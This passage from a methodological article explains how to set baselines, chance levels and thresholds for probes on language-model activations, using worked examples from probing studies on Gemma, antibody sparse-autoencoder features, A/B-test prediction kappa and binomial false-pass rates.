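| Text and choice | superficial cues are enough | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) | no |
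| Elimination | the other states are enough | about 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) | no |

The probe got 6 of the 293 pairs right, and the text-and-choice baseline got 57. Independent guessing would get about 8. The interval for the probe's margin over the text-and-choice baseline lies entirely below zero, so the probe was clearly worse.

The one pass is not evidence for the probe. The prompt-average baseline got no pair right, which would be very unlikely if it guessed independently in each world. Averaging removes word order, so the two prompts in a pair probably gave the baseline almost the same input, and it named the same state for both. The same answer can't be right in both worlds if the state has changed. The baseline scored below chance (1/36), so a probe that was itself slightly below chance could beat it.

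The elimination baseline was also weaker than its design suggests. It relies on probes built the same way as the main probe, and each of these predicted its state correctly only 24% to 31% of the time on validation data, compared with 17% for guessing. The baseline's low score therefore shows little about whether elimination works.

Comparing this probe with chance alone would have led to the same conclusion, but it would not have shown how much can be predicted from the prompt. If the probe had scored 0.10, it would have got 29 pairs right, more than three times as many as guessing, and a study with no other baseline could have reported that Gemma represents the paths it rejects. Yet the text-and-choice baseline, whose only input from Gemma is one letter, scores almost twice as high.

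Part of the shortcut comes from the rule for each action, which names the first state on its branch, so anyone who knows Gemma's choice can identify both first states. If the baseline only ruled these out and guessed among the other four candidates, it would score 1/16, or about 0.06. Other features of the text must account for the rest of its score. With a baseline this high, the probe would have needed to score at least about 0.24 to pass, judging by the width of the interval.

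### A target that elimination could recover

After the test, Sion searched the development data for the cause of the failure. Simple linear probes read Gemma's choice from the activations with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, so the recordings were sound. But the original probe could not even find the first state on the chosen path, which the prompt names next to the chosen action. The probe had failed to match activations to names, regardless of what Gemma represented about the other branch.

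The problem was probably *e(c)*, which describes a name in isolation. Sion replaced it with Gemma's activations on reading the name in the prompt, which depend on the preceding text and can reflect the state's place in the graph. The best configuration then identified the unchosen second state in both worlds of about 69% of pairs, up from almost none. This was exploratory work on data that Sion had already inspected, but it shows how much a score can depend on the way a probe represents its candidates.

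The new score had a different flaw. Only two states lie at the second step, one on each branch, so a decoder that can find the chosen state can answer with the other one without any information about the unchosen path. Sion built such a decoder, and it got 81.8% of pairs right, compared with 68.8% for the probe. Elimination had seemed harmless because its baseline scored only 0.020, but that baseline used the representation of names that did not work.

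A larger test set would not have solved this problem, because both explanations predict a high score. Sion had already prepared a new confirmatory protocol but abandoned it and redesigned the worlds.

In the new worlds, the first state on each branch has two continuations of equal length, and only one leads to a reward. On the unchosen branch of the earlier example, R might lead to both S and V. In one world of a pair, S leads to the reward and V to a dead end. In the other, two rules swap these roles. The best action, the chosen path and the list of states stay the same, so finding the chosen state is no longer enough to determine the answer.

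Sion also placed the swapped rules after the point where the prompt introduces S and V. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at those names cannot depend on rules that come later. These activations were bit-for-bit identical in all 1,000 pairs that Sion checked. A decoder that uses only these activations and Gemma's choice must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and it will be right in exactly one. To exceed 0.50 accuracy, a decoder must use the activations recorded just before Gemma's answer.

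### Why 0.25 was the wrong chance level

Sion first planned to count a pair as a success if the probe chose correctly between S and V in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying is valid only if the two answers are independent. The table shows three decoders that use no information about which continuation leads to the reward.

| Decoder | First world (correct: S) | Second world (correct: V) | Accuracy per world | Pairs with both right |
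|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses separately | S or V at random | S or V at random | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Repeats its answer | S or V at random | the same state | 0.50 | 0 |
| Switches its answer | S or V at random | the other state | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third decoder gets both answers in a pair right whenever its first guess is right, which happens half the time. A probe could behave like this if the activations reflected the swap of the two rules but not which order belongs to which answer. On 140 pairs, an assumed chance level of 0.25 predicts 35 successes, give or take about five, but this decoder would get about 70. In Sion's simulation of such a decoder, the original rule gave a false positive in 100% of datasets.

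The general limits appear in Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. If the accuracies on the two members of a pair are *A₀* and *A₁*, the share *R* of pairs with both right can lie anywhere in the range

*max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(A₀, A₁)*.

If two accuracies are both 0.50, the fraction correct on both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.50. Jiang and Zhai needed the formula for a test in which models answer the same question in two wordings. On the longest problems, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73.1%, so it could have answered anywhere from 46% to 73% of the questions correctly in both wordings. It answered 56.8% correctly in both.

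The formula also applies to the 1/36 in Sion's first test. With an accuracy of 1/6 in each world, the paired score can be anything from 0 to 0.167, depending on how the two answers are linked, so Sion treats 1/36 only as a rough reference. The text-and-choice baseline's 0.195 is above the upper limit, but only by about eight pairs.

Chance levels can be miscalculated in the same way on Winoground, a benchmark with groups of two images and two captions. A model rates how well each caption fits each image, which gives four ratings per group. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) explains that a model that rates at random has a 1/4 chance of assigning the right caption to both images, and a 1/4 chance of assigning the right image to both captions. Its chance of doing both is 1/6, not the 1/16 that multiplying would give, because both tasks use the same four ratings. The model succeeds at both if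 the two correct combinations have the two highest ratings, and each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to rank highest.

The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) compares the two possible ways to match the whole group and chooses the one with the higher total, so random ratings succeed half the time. Under this rule, the score of the image–text model SigLIP-B16 rose from 10.25% to 67%, but the chance level also rose, from 17% to 50%. Comparing 67% with the old chance level would greatly overstate the result.

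Sion corrected the rule by scoring each world separately against 0.50, so that linked answers do not distort the average. The test uses one mean per family because results within a family are not independent. If the probe has no information, a family's mean is as likely to be a given distance above 0.50 as below it. The test therefore flips the signs of these differences at random many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the observed one. On simulated data without a signal, the corrected rule detected a signal in 2.5% of datasets with independent answers and 2.2% of datasets with switched answers, in line with its 2.5% limit. Sion made the change before recording activations for the new worlds.

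### Positive controls and the repaired test

In the first run with the new design, the probe picked the right continuation of the unchosen path 47.9% of the time. Sion classed the run as inconclusive rather than negative because the probe failed a positive control, a question whose answer the activations ought to contain. The probe had to name the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80, but it scored 0.399. That is almost five times chance, but a probe that misses most of the easy cases could also miss a real signal in the hard ones.

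More data and another layer solved the problem. As the number of training worlds grew from about 218 to 852, accuracy on the control rose from 0.394 to 0.752, and it reached 0.886 on new families with a larger extension of the dataset. Sion chose the layer using only the control, so the choice could not favour either outcome on the unchosen path. In a second control, the probe identified the rewarded continuation of the chosen path with 0.756 accuracy (chance is 0.50).

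Both controls passed, but the accuracy for the unchosen path was 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, *p* = 0.18), so Sion detected no lead over 0.50. The controls make this result more informative than the failure on the sealed test, because the same kind of probe had found comparable information about the chosen path.

However, the second control is an imperfect match because it includes worlds in which the activations at the candidates' names differ within a pair, which helps the probe. When Sion restricted the comparison to the 26 families without such differences, the accuracy for the chosen path was still 0.712, but the interval ran from 0.596 to 0.827. In Gemma, the chosen path may be easier to read than the rejected one. Sion found this contrast after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis for another study.

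A test can also pass its controls and still be too weak to detect a small effect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of affective audio, reports a physiological analysis whose controls worked and whose result was clearly negative. A power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to reveal any plausible effect. Sion faced a similar limit, since a new test with 600 families would detect an effect only about 35% of the time if the true accuracy were about 0.52. Sion therefore ran no sealed test of the repaired design, and all its results remain exploratory.

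Researchers can measure sensitivity directly by counting how many known cases a test finds. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this for a test that intervenes on a model's activations. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the control directions. In the larger Pythia-410M, the controls often had the wrong effect, so they could not validate the test there.

### What a failed gate leaves open

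*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that a probe can prove a distinction is present in a model's activations, but can prove it is absent only if the probe discards no information. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the activations must differ. If the outputs are the same, the activations may still differ in a way that the probe discards. *Excess Separability* (2026), drawing on Belinkov's review, notes that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier cannot read the property at the chosen point in the network.

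Some failures are still informative. Sion argues that a negative result from a sensitive test with enough data must count against a specific hypothesis, since otherwise no result could refute one. The result of the repaired test counts against the claim that this type of probe can read the rejected continuation about as easily as the chosen one. It has little bearing on other probes, layers or positions in the text.

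The same probe did find information about the unchosen path when the order changed so that the swapped rules came before the names S and V. Its accuracy was then 0.703, compared with 0.517 for the best control that lacked the activations recorded before the answer. This would barely pass a joint gate of 0.70 with a ten-point margin. But the interval for the probe's accuracy runs from 0.648 to 0.758, the comparison with the controls was not planned, and Sion did not train those controls specifically for this order.

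*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports positive results with a different method. The researchers trained small models to find paths through graphs with two correct routes and one decoy. They compressed the activations from the whole prompt into short codes and measured how much information the codes held about each route. When a model gave one correct route, its activations contained 6 to 8 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.5 to 1.8 times as much on long ones. This ratio compares one route with another and includes no baseline computed from the text alone, so a cue in the prompt that marks correct routes could contribute to it. The setting also differs from Sion's, because these models learned the task in training and the unused route was a correct answer.

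## How the threshold numbers are chosen

Sadhu and colleagues accept any margin clearly above zero, while Reblitz-Richardson requires ten points. The definition of a probe doesn't determine the margin, so researchers have to choose both a number and a scale. They may require a fixed lead over a trivial classifier, correct the score for chance, or compare it with the best attainable score or with shuffled data. Some studies below apply thresholds to single features or to a language model's answers instead of probes, but the arithmetic is the same.

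### Always answering yes

When a property is rare, researchers often use F1 instead of accuracy. Precision, *P*, is the share of a classifier's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of the real positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*.

A classifier that always answers "yes" finds every positive, so its recall is 1. Its precision is *π*, the share of positives in the data. Its score is therefore

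*F1 = 2π / (1 + π)*.

Random guessing can't be expected to get a higher F1 than always answering "yes". A guesser that answers "yes" with probability *q* has a precision of about *π* and a recall of about *q*. Its F1 is therefore roughly *2πq / (π + q)*, which rises with *q* and is highest at *q* = 1.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) required a lead of more than 0.2 over this baseline. They studied p-IgGen, a small language model trained on antibody sequences instead of text. To find candidate features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. They looked for latents that indicate which of six genes, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6, contributed a particular segment of an antibody.

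They used a logistic regression to select 500 latents, averaged each latent's activity over a sequence, and scaled the averages. They then tried five activity cutoffs for counting a latent as "on". A latent qualified as a feature if its F1 passed the threshold at any of the five cutoffs.

The required score depends heavily on how common the property is. If 10% of the examples are positive, the baseline of always answering "yes" scores 0.182, and a latent needs more than 0.382. At 50%, the baseline is 0.667 and a latent needs more than 0.867. At 90%, the baseline is 0.947 and a latent would need more than 1.147, which is impossible. No latent can pass if two thirds or more of the examples are positive. The result also depends on which class counts as positive. A perfect detector of a property that 90% of antibodies have would fail, but it would pass easily if the researchers swapped "yes"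 and "no".

The table gives the best latent for each gene in the model's last layer. The gene shares and leads are calculated from the published scores and thresholds.

| Gene | Share of antibodies | Always "yes" | Score to exceed | Best latent | Lead | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGHJ1 | 2% | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.322 | yes |
| IGHJ2 | 11% | 0.193 | 0.393 | 0.758 | 0.565 | yes |
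| IGHJ3 | 9% | 0.164 | 0.364 | 0.866 | 0.702 | yes |
| IGHJ4 | 34% | 0.513 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.239 | yes |
| IGHJ5 | 25% | 0.398 | 0.598 | 0.486 | 0.088 | no |
| IGHJ6 | 19% | 0.317 | 0.517 | 0.866 | 0.549 | yes |

The IGHJ1 latent passes with an F1 of 0.366, while the IGHJ5 latent fails with 0.486. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant to test whether a latent carries information, because IGHJ1 is so rare that guessing would give an F1 near zero. But at an F1 of 0.366, at least one of the latent's precision and recall is 0.366 or lower, so it is not a reliable detector.

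Haque and colleagues adapted their procedure from Simon and Zou's *InterPLM* (2024), which studied general protein models and used a flat F1 cut-off of 0.5. On the antibody data, a latent that is always on would pass that cut-off as a detector of IGHJ4, because always answering "yes" scores 0.513. Combining the two rules gives a joint threshold with a minimum F1 of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2 over the baseline. IGHJ1 and IGHJ5 would fail it, and the other four genes would pass.

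In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou also picked the best of several activity levels, but they then scored the selected features again on separate test data. The antibody scores come from the same validation data used to choose the best latent and level, so luck may have raised them slightly.

Haque and colleagues call their cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" and expect latents just below it to have meaningful correlations too. They also amplified the three best IGHJ4 latents to see whether the model would generate more antibodies with that gene. Only one of the three had passed the threshold, and none of them changed the output predictably, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a lead of 0.2 separates latents that control the output from those that don't.

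### 75.8% correct and worse than chance

Cohen's kappa allows for a high baseline by dividing the lead over chance by the largest lead possible:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*.

Here *p_o* is the observed accuracy, and *p_e* is the accuracy expected if the classifier gave the same number of each answer but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

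*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used kappa to evaluate a language model that predicts A/B test results. In an A/B test, a company shows some visitors the original web page (A) and others a changed version (B) to see which leads to more sales or sign-ups. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given screenshots of both pages and voted many times on each test. Dooskin works at Squoosh, which sells a product of this kind, and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

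The model's votes were unanimous on 33 of the 109 tests that Dooskin held out. The table below compares those 33 predictions with the actual winners.

| | A won | B won |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose A | 0 | 6 |
| Model chose B | 2 | 25 |

The model was right 25 times out of 33, an accuracy of 75.8%. It chose A in 6 of the 33 tests, and A won 2 of them, so the expected accuracy is

*p_e = (6/33 × 2/33) + (27/33 × 31/33) = 0.780*.

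Kappa is then *(0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.100*. Most of the model's answers were right because B nearly always won. Kappa is negative because all six of its A answers were wrong, which is slightly worse than if it had placed them at random.

This model would pass an accuracy threshold of 70% but fail a required margin over the majority-class baseline, because always choosing B is right 93.9% of the time. Kappa and the margin agree here, but they can disagree. If the model had still chosen A six times, but two of those choices had been the tests that A won, its accuracy would be 87.9%, six points below always choosing B, yet its kappa would be 0.45. Kappa increases when the model finds the rare winners, whereas the margin depends only on the total number of errors. The choice between them depends on whether missing a rare case is worse for the study than raising a false alarm.

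Kappa is also unstable when one class is rare. If one of the model's six choices had been one of the two A winners, kappa would have been 0.175 instead of −0.100. Dooskin's 95% interval runs from −0.200 to 0, and the verdict on the 33 predictions is "inconclusive".

### A share of the best attainable score

If the best probe on a difficult dataset scores 75%, an accuracy threshold of 80% rejects every probe. One remedy is to compare a probe's score with the best score anyone has reached on that dataset. In the 2024 online report *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw did this for probes that separate true from false statements in Llama-2-13b-chat.

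The study trained about 1,500 probes, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on all 18 datasets. For each dataset, the reference score was the test accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, which mishajw chose using separate validation data. A probe's recovered accuracy is its accuracy divided by this reference score, capped at 100%. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80%, and the best probe recovered 92.8% on average.

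Recovered accuracy does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. On a dataset with two equally common answers and a reference accuracy of 0.95, guessing recovers 53%, and a probe needs an accuracy of 0.76 to recover 80%. If the reference were only 0.62, guessing would recover 81% and pass the 80% threshold. One reader objected in the comments that a random probe would recover 100%. mishajw replied that the reference comes from the best of all the probes, so a random probe would probably do poorly. This answers the objection as stated, but guessing could still pass on a dataset where even the best probe does badly. mishajw also describes the reference scores as sensible but does not list them in the reply. The report gives one, 99.3%, for statements that combine two claims about cities.

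Subtracting chance from both scores would solve the problem:

*share = (A − chance) / (C − chance)*,

where *C* is the reference score. For the dataset about cities, recovering 80% takes an accuracy of 0.794. If guessing scores 0.50, this is only 60% of the distance from chance to the reference.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used a scale of this kind for speech recognition models. They trained each model on one language and abruptly switched to another, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They then used linear probes to test whether the activations still distinguished the sounds of the first language. In one example, the models learned German and then French. The researchers set 0% at the probe result for a model trained only on French, and 100% at the result for a model trained only on German. The 0% point is a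 stricter baseline than chance because it includes everything about German sounds that a model can learn from French.

The scale becomes unreliable when its two end points are close together, because dividing by a small difference magnifies noise. Plantinga and colleagues stopped using the upper end point for this reason in a related analysis of how similarly two models represent speech.

### Shuffled activations instead of a cut-off of 30

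Some measurements have neither a trivial classifier nor a best score to base a threshold on. Reblitz-Richardson met this problem when testing whether a direction in a model's activations lies among a group of moral directions, measured by how much of the direction falls within the group. At the last token before OLMo-3 answers, directions already known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score at that position therefore can't show that a direction has nothing to do with morality.

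The cause was that the activations at this token vary along very few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

*PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²*,

where each *λ* is the variance along one independent direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one has a variance of 97 and the other three have a variance of 1, the ratio is only 1.06. Reblitz-Richardson's first rule rejected any position with a ratio below 30. The last token before the answer scored 14.7 in OLMo-3 and between 8.6 and 10.2 in three other models.

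The trouble with the fixed cut-off is that the ratio depends on the number of texts. With *n* texts it cannot exceed *n* − 1, and it falls well short of its true value long before reaching that limit. For normally distributed data, a true ratio *d* gives a measured ratio of roughly

*1 / (1/d + 1/n)*.

With 64 texts, a position whose true ratio is 40 measures about 25 and falls below the threshold of 30. With 240 texts, it measures about 34 and passes. A position would need a true ratio of about 56 to reach 30 with 64 texts. Reblitz-Richardson found positions that measured 22 to 29 with 64 samples. These ratios were higher than expected from sampling alone, but the rule rejected the positions.

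The replacement uses a reference computed from the same data. Reblitz-Richardson takes a table with one row per text and one column per activation number, and shuffles each column separately. This keeps each column's variance but removes the correlations between columns. The participation ratio of the shuffled table is the value to expect without those correlations. Both ratios come from the same number of texts, so a small sample lowers both.

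In all four models, the ratio at the last token before the answer was between 4% and 8% of its shuffled reference. The ratios at tokens within the request were 2.6 to 9.4 times higher. One of these ratios, in Llama-3.1-8B, was 26.7, so the old rule would have rejected a position that Reblitz-Richardson considers sound.

Shuffling corrects for the sample size, but the new rule still requires a judgement about how far below the reference is too far. It rejects positions at "a few percent" of the reference, and this description comes from the same four models that it is meant to sort.

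### Good results that strict thresholds reject

The shuffled reference also led the rule to wrongly flag the last token before the answer in GPT-OSS-20B as unusable, because the participation ratio there is 8% of the reference. Known moral directions scored 0.53 at that position and random directions scored 0.48, so the test does work there. Reblitz-Richardson therefore judges a position by comparing known directions with random ones, and treats a low participation ratio only as a warning.

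One wrong flag in four is too small a sample to estimate precisely how often this happens. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 81%. To narrow it, researchers would need many positions where they know a signal is present, and Reblitz-Richardson has no such collection.

A stricter threshold can find more real problems, but sometimes it only raises more false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a check on safety probes that stay fixed while the underlying model changes. The check flags a case when an estimate falls below 0.5 or rises above 2. With these limits, it flagged 26 of 27 damaged cases in one set. Raising the lower limit to 0.67 caught the last one, but the check then also flagged all three undamaged cases. Among 156 other cases, the stricter limit added six flags, none of them for a damaged case.

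A strict threshold can also leave too little data. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) keeps only answers that the model itself rates as clearly right or clearly wrong. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, only 14.0% of OLMo's answers to mathematics questions remain. The same threshold removes a much smaller share of Qwen's answers, because Qwen's ratings are mostly near 0 or 1, while many of OLMo's are near 0.5.

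*Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), a study of whether language models retrieve molecular properties from memory, uses a constant to set the minimum evidence needed to test a case. The test detected the known signal in all 22 positive controls at every setting except the highest, where none of the 22 had enough evidence to be tested.

Testing many latents together can show whether a threshold has rejected something real. No single latent in the antibody model passed for IGHJ5, and the best one had an F1 of 0.486. But a logistic regression on all the latents identified the same gene with an F1 of 0.95. It is therefore right to reject the claim that one latent represents IGHJ5, but it would be wrong to conclude that the latents contain no usable information about it.

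### Before or after the results

A researcher who has already seen the scores can choose a threshold that gives the conclusion they prefer. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this by fixing their 12-of-20 rule in advance. Dooskin's study has some thresholds set before the scores were seen and some set after, so it shows what fixing a threshold in advance can achieve.

The vote margin on an A/B test is the difference between the model's votes for A and for B, divided by the total number of votes. A split of 16 to 4 gives 0.6. Dooskin counted a prediction only if its vote margin reached a minimum, and compared four minimums after seeing the results. The last column includes only A/B tests with a statistically significant winner, because 44% of the winners in the collection were not statistically significant.

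| Vote margin required | Share of tests with a prediction | Kappa, all winners | Kappa, significant winners only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| 1.0 (unanimous) | 25% | 0.268 | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

In the last column, only the 0.6 requirement has an interval entirely above zero. But the four intervals overlap so much that the data don't show 0.6 to be better than 0.8. Dooskin labels the result exploratory and notes that choosing from four thresholds may have made it look better than it is.

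Dooskin fixed the rule for the held-out test in advance, but the rule required unanimous votes, so the test never checked the 0.6 requirement on new data. The test set was also too small. Dooskin had calculated that confirmation would take about 140 unanimous predictions, but the set could be expected to provide only 33. The rule therefore excluded a verdict of "confirmed" from the start, which prevented an exaggerated claim but left the question unsettled.

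A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor choice. Dooskin also compared Gemini 3 Flash with a more expensive model and decided beforehand to call them equivalent if the whole interval for the difference in kappa lay within 0.20 of zero. The interval ran from −0.152 to 0.076, so the models counted as equivalent. But Flash's own kappa in that comparison was only 0.214, so the limit allowed a difference nearly as large as Flash's kappa itself. With a limit of 0.10, the same data would have been inconclusive.

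Researchers can also use thresholds to choose which data to include in a study. Plantinga and colleagues removed 5 of their 93 speech models because probes on the middle layer scored below 50%. The probes chose among 51 speech sounds, so guessing would score about 2% if all the sounds were equally common. The removed models may therefore have represented a good deal about speech. Plantinga and colleagues describe them as outliers and suggest that they failed to distinguish one or more common sounds.

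Excluding models for low probe accuracy is a problem because probe accuracy is also the outcome under study. Two of the five excluded models belonged to a control group that had learned a different first language, leaving four of its six models. Removing low scores raises the control group's average. That makes it harder to show that early exposure to the tested language gives an extra advantage over the controls, but easier to show that the controls outperform models trained on only one language. Plantinga and colleagues report both findings. They could have avoided the problem by excluding models based on transcription errors, which don't depend on the probe, or by reporting the results with and without the five models.

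### Varying the threshold

When a threshold has no firm justification, researchers can repeat the analysis with other values. Liu and Deng (2026) did this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, where they set out to count the features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 that stand for a recognisable word or concept. They used the model's weights to calculate which tokens each feature is most closely tied to. To be counted, a feature had to meet three requirements: its ten closest tokens had to be similar in spelling, those tokens had to be similar in the model's own representation, and the feature's influence had to be concentrated on a few tokens.

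All three measures vary smoothly across features, with no gap to suggest a cut-off. After inspecting examples by hand, Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer and applied the same three numbers to every other layer. If the three measures were independent, 12.5% of the features in that first layer would pass, and if they always agreed, 50% would. The measures are moderately correlated, so the actual share should be between the two.

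They then moved all three cut-offs together, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. The table shows the average share of features that pass in four of their six analyses. "Output" refers to tokens that a feature makes more likely, and "input" to tokens that activate it. The last column gives the lowest rank correlation between the layer-by-layer pattern at the median and the pattern at any other setting.

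| Model and side | 25th | 40th | Median | 60th | 75th | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, output | 50.5% | 33.7% | 25.6% | 18.9% | 10.0% | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, output | 33.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 15.4% | 6.9% | 0.971 |
| Gemma-2-2B, input | 48.8% | 32.2% | 24.7% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, input | 12.5% | 10.1% | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.785 |

The share of meaningful features in Gemma-2-9B can be half or a tenth, depending on the cut-off, so the 25.6% at the median depends partly on that choice. The pattern across layers is much more stable. On the output side, layers with many passing features at one cut-off also have many at the others. On the input side, the pattern is less stable over the full range, and correlations stay above 0.87 only between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

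Liu and Deng also checked their labels against those of another language model, which judged whether a feature's top tokens shared one meaning. Agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.83. But they sampled only features that met all three requirements or none, leaving out those that met one or two, where the exact cut-offs matter most. The high kappa shows that the labels are right in clear cases, but it gives little reason to choose the median as the cut-off over the 40th or 60th percentile.

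A sweep can also show how close a verdict is to changing. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) calls an anomaly detector blind to a type of anomaly if it scores below 60. The overall conclusion required three conditions, which all held at every tested cut-off from 57.5 to 70, so raising the cut-off as far as 70 would not change the conclusion. At 55 and below, which is a slightly more lenient standard for detection, one condition failed because too few detectors counted as blind. The sweep was run after the results were seen, and the paper presents it only as a description.

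The same check is easy to apply to a joint threshold. None of Kazei's six probes beats the strongest prompt-based baseline by ten points, but one passes if the required margin is eight points, two pass if it is five points, and five pass if it is two points.

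## How often a weak probe passes

A probe's score on a small test set depends partly on which examples are in it, so a probe that has learned nothing can pass the thresholds by luck, and a good probe can fail. We can calculate how often each happens from the number of test examples. Most of the arithmetic predates joint thresholds, because neuroscientists who decode brain signals and statisticians who design drug trials had the same problem.

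### Guessing past 0.60

Suppose a probe has no signal, so it labels each example in a balanced two-class test correctly with probability 0.5. If the examples are independent, the probability that it gets at least *k* of *n* right is

*P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ*,

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* examples out of *n*.

With 16 examples, an accuracy threshold of 0.60 requires at least 10 correct answers, since 9 would be only 56%. Of the 65,536 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 14,893 have at least 10 right, so the probe passes 22.7% of the time. The table gives this rate for three test sizes, along with two complications explained below.

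| Test examples | Correct answers needed | False passes, one layer | False passes, best of 16 independent layers | False passes, one layer, paired answers right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 23% | 98% | 36% |
| 80 | 48 | 5% | 53% | 13% |
| 400 | 240 | 0.004% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

Raising the threshold to 0.70 reduces the single-layer rate to 3.8% with 16 examples and 0.02% with 80. But a probe with a weak signal is harder to exclude than one with none. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.65 passes 29% of the time with 16 examples, 21% with 80 and 2% with 400. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.75, which should pass, fails 37%, 12% and 1% of the time at those sample sizes.

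Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, warned neuroscientists about this problem. They generated 100 datasets of pure noise, divided each into arbitrary classes and trained three kinds of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 examples, accuracy could reach 70% for two classes and 50% for four. Changing the number of cross-validation folds or repeating the procedure hardly helped, and testing on one example at a time made the scores more variable. They found similar results in brain recordings made before a stimulus, when there was nothing to decode.

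They recommend replacing the theoretical chance level with a threshold from the binomial formula. For two classes and a 5% false-pass rate, their table shows that a classifier must exceed 70.0% with 20 examples, 58.7% with 80 and 54.0% with 400. With 80 examples, 58.7% is 47 correct answers, so the classifier needs 48, which is exactly 60%. A fixed threshold of 0.60 is therefore a 5% test at 80 examples, but it is much too lenient at 16 and stricter than a 5% false-pass rate requires at 400.

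Brain-decoding studies still use this idea. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, which includes a moral-versus-neutral classification task, simulates a classifier that guesses in proportion to the class frequencies and uses the upper end of that classifier's one-sided 95% interval as the chance level.

The binomial formula assumes independent answers, and cross-validation violates this assumption because the classifiers share training data. Combrisson and Jerbi note that the formula can then make a result look more significant than it is, especially with fewer than 100 examples. They describe a permutation test, in which researchers repeatedly shuffle the labels, then train and test the classifier again. The real score passes at the 5% level if it is higher than 95% of the shuffled scores. In their simulations, the permutation thresholds were close to the binomial ones and slightly stricter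 for small samples.

### The best of 16 layers

A researcher who trains a probe on each of 16 layers and reports the best score gives luck 16 chances. If one layer passes by luck with probability *p* and the layers are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁶*.

With 16 examples, this raises the false-pass rate from 23% to 98%. The most likely best score is then 11 correct (68.8%), the same score the untrained OLMo-2 got in four of its six moral categories.

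Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes make many of the same mistakes and are not independent. If all 16 probes gave identical answers, the rate would stay at 23%. The true rate lies somewhere between 23% and the rate for independent probes.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using other data, as Bollepally and colleagues did. A researcher who has no other data can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-pass rate by the number of comparisons. Keeping the overall rate at 5% for 16 layers means letting each layer pass by luck only 0.31% of the time. With 80 examples, this raises the requirement from 48 correct answers to 53, or 66%. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, a brain-decoding study, corrected for 14 comparisons this way, which raised its threshold from 167 to 175 correct answers out of 300.

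The correction is stricter than necessary when the layers resemble each other. A permutation test can avoid this if researchers repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer, with shuffled labels. The best shuffled scores then reflect how similar the layers are.

### Sentences in pairs

The formula also assumes that the test examples are independent. In the OLMo-2 study, the 16 test sentences for each moral category come from 8 pairs. Suppose a probe always puts the two sentences in a pair in opposite classes, but which sentence goes in which class is random. It then gets both right or both wrong, so the 16 sentences amount to 8 coin tosses. The probe passes the 0.60 threshold if it gets at least 5 of the 8 pairs right, which happens 36% of the time.

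More generally, if *ρ* is the correlation between being right on one sentence and being right on the other, the effective number of examples is

*n / (1 + ρ)*.

If a probe always gets both sentences in a pair right or both wrong, *ρ* is 1 and the effective sample is half the nominal one. But pairing can also have the opposite effect. A probe that responds mainly to the words the two sentences share will give both the same label, so it gets exactly one right in each pair, scores 50% and never passes. Pairing therefore reduces the effective sample only if the probe tends to give the two sentences different labels.

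Researchers can allow for either case by resampling whole pairs instead of single sentences when they calculate an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a function for data grouped in this way.

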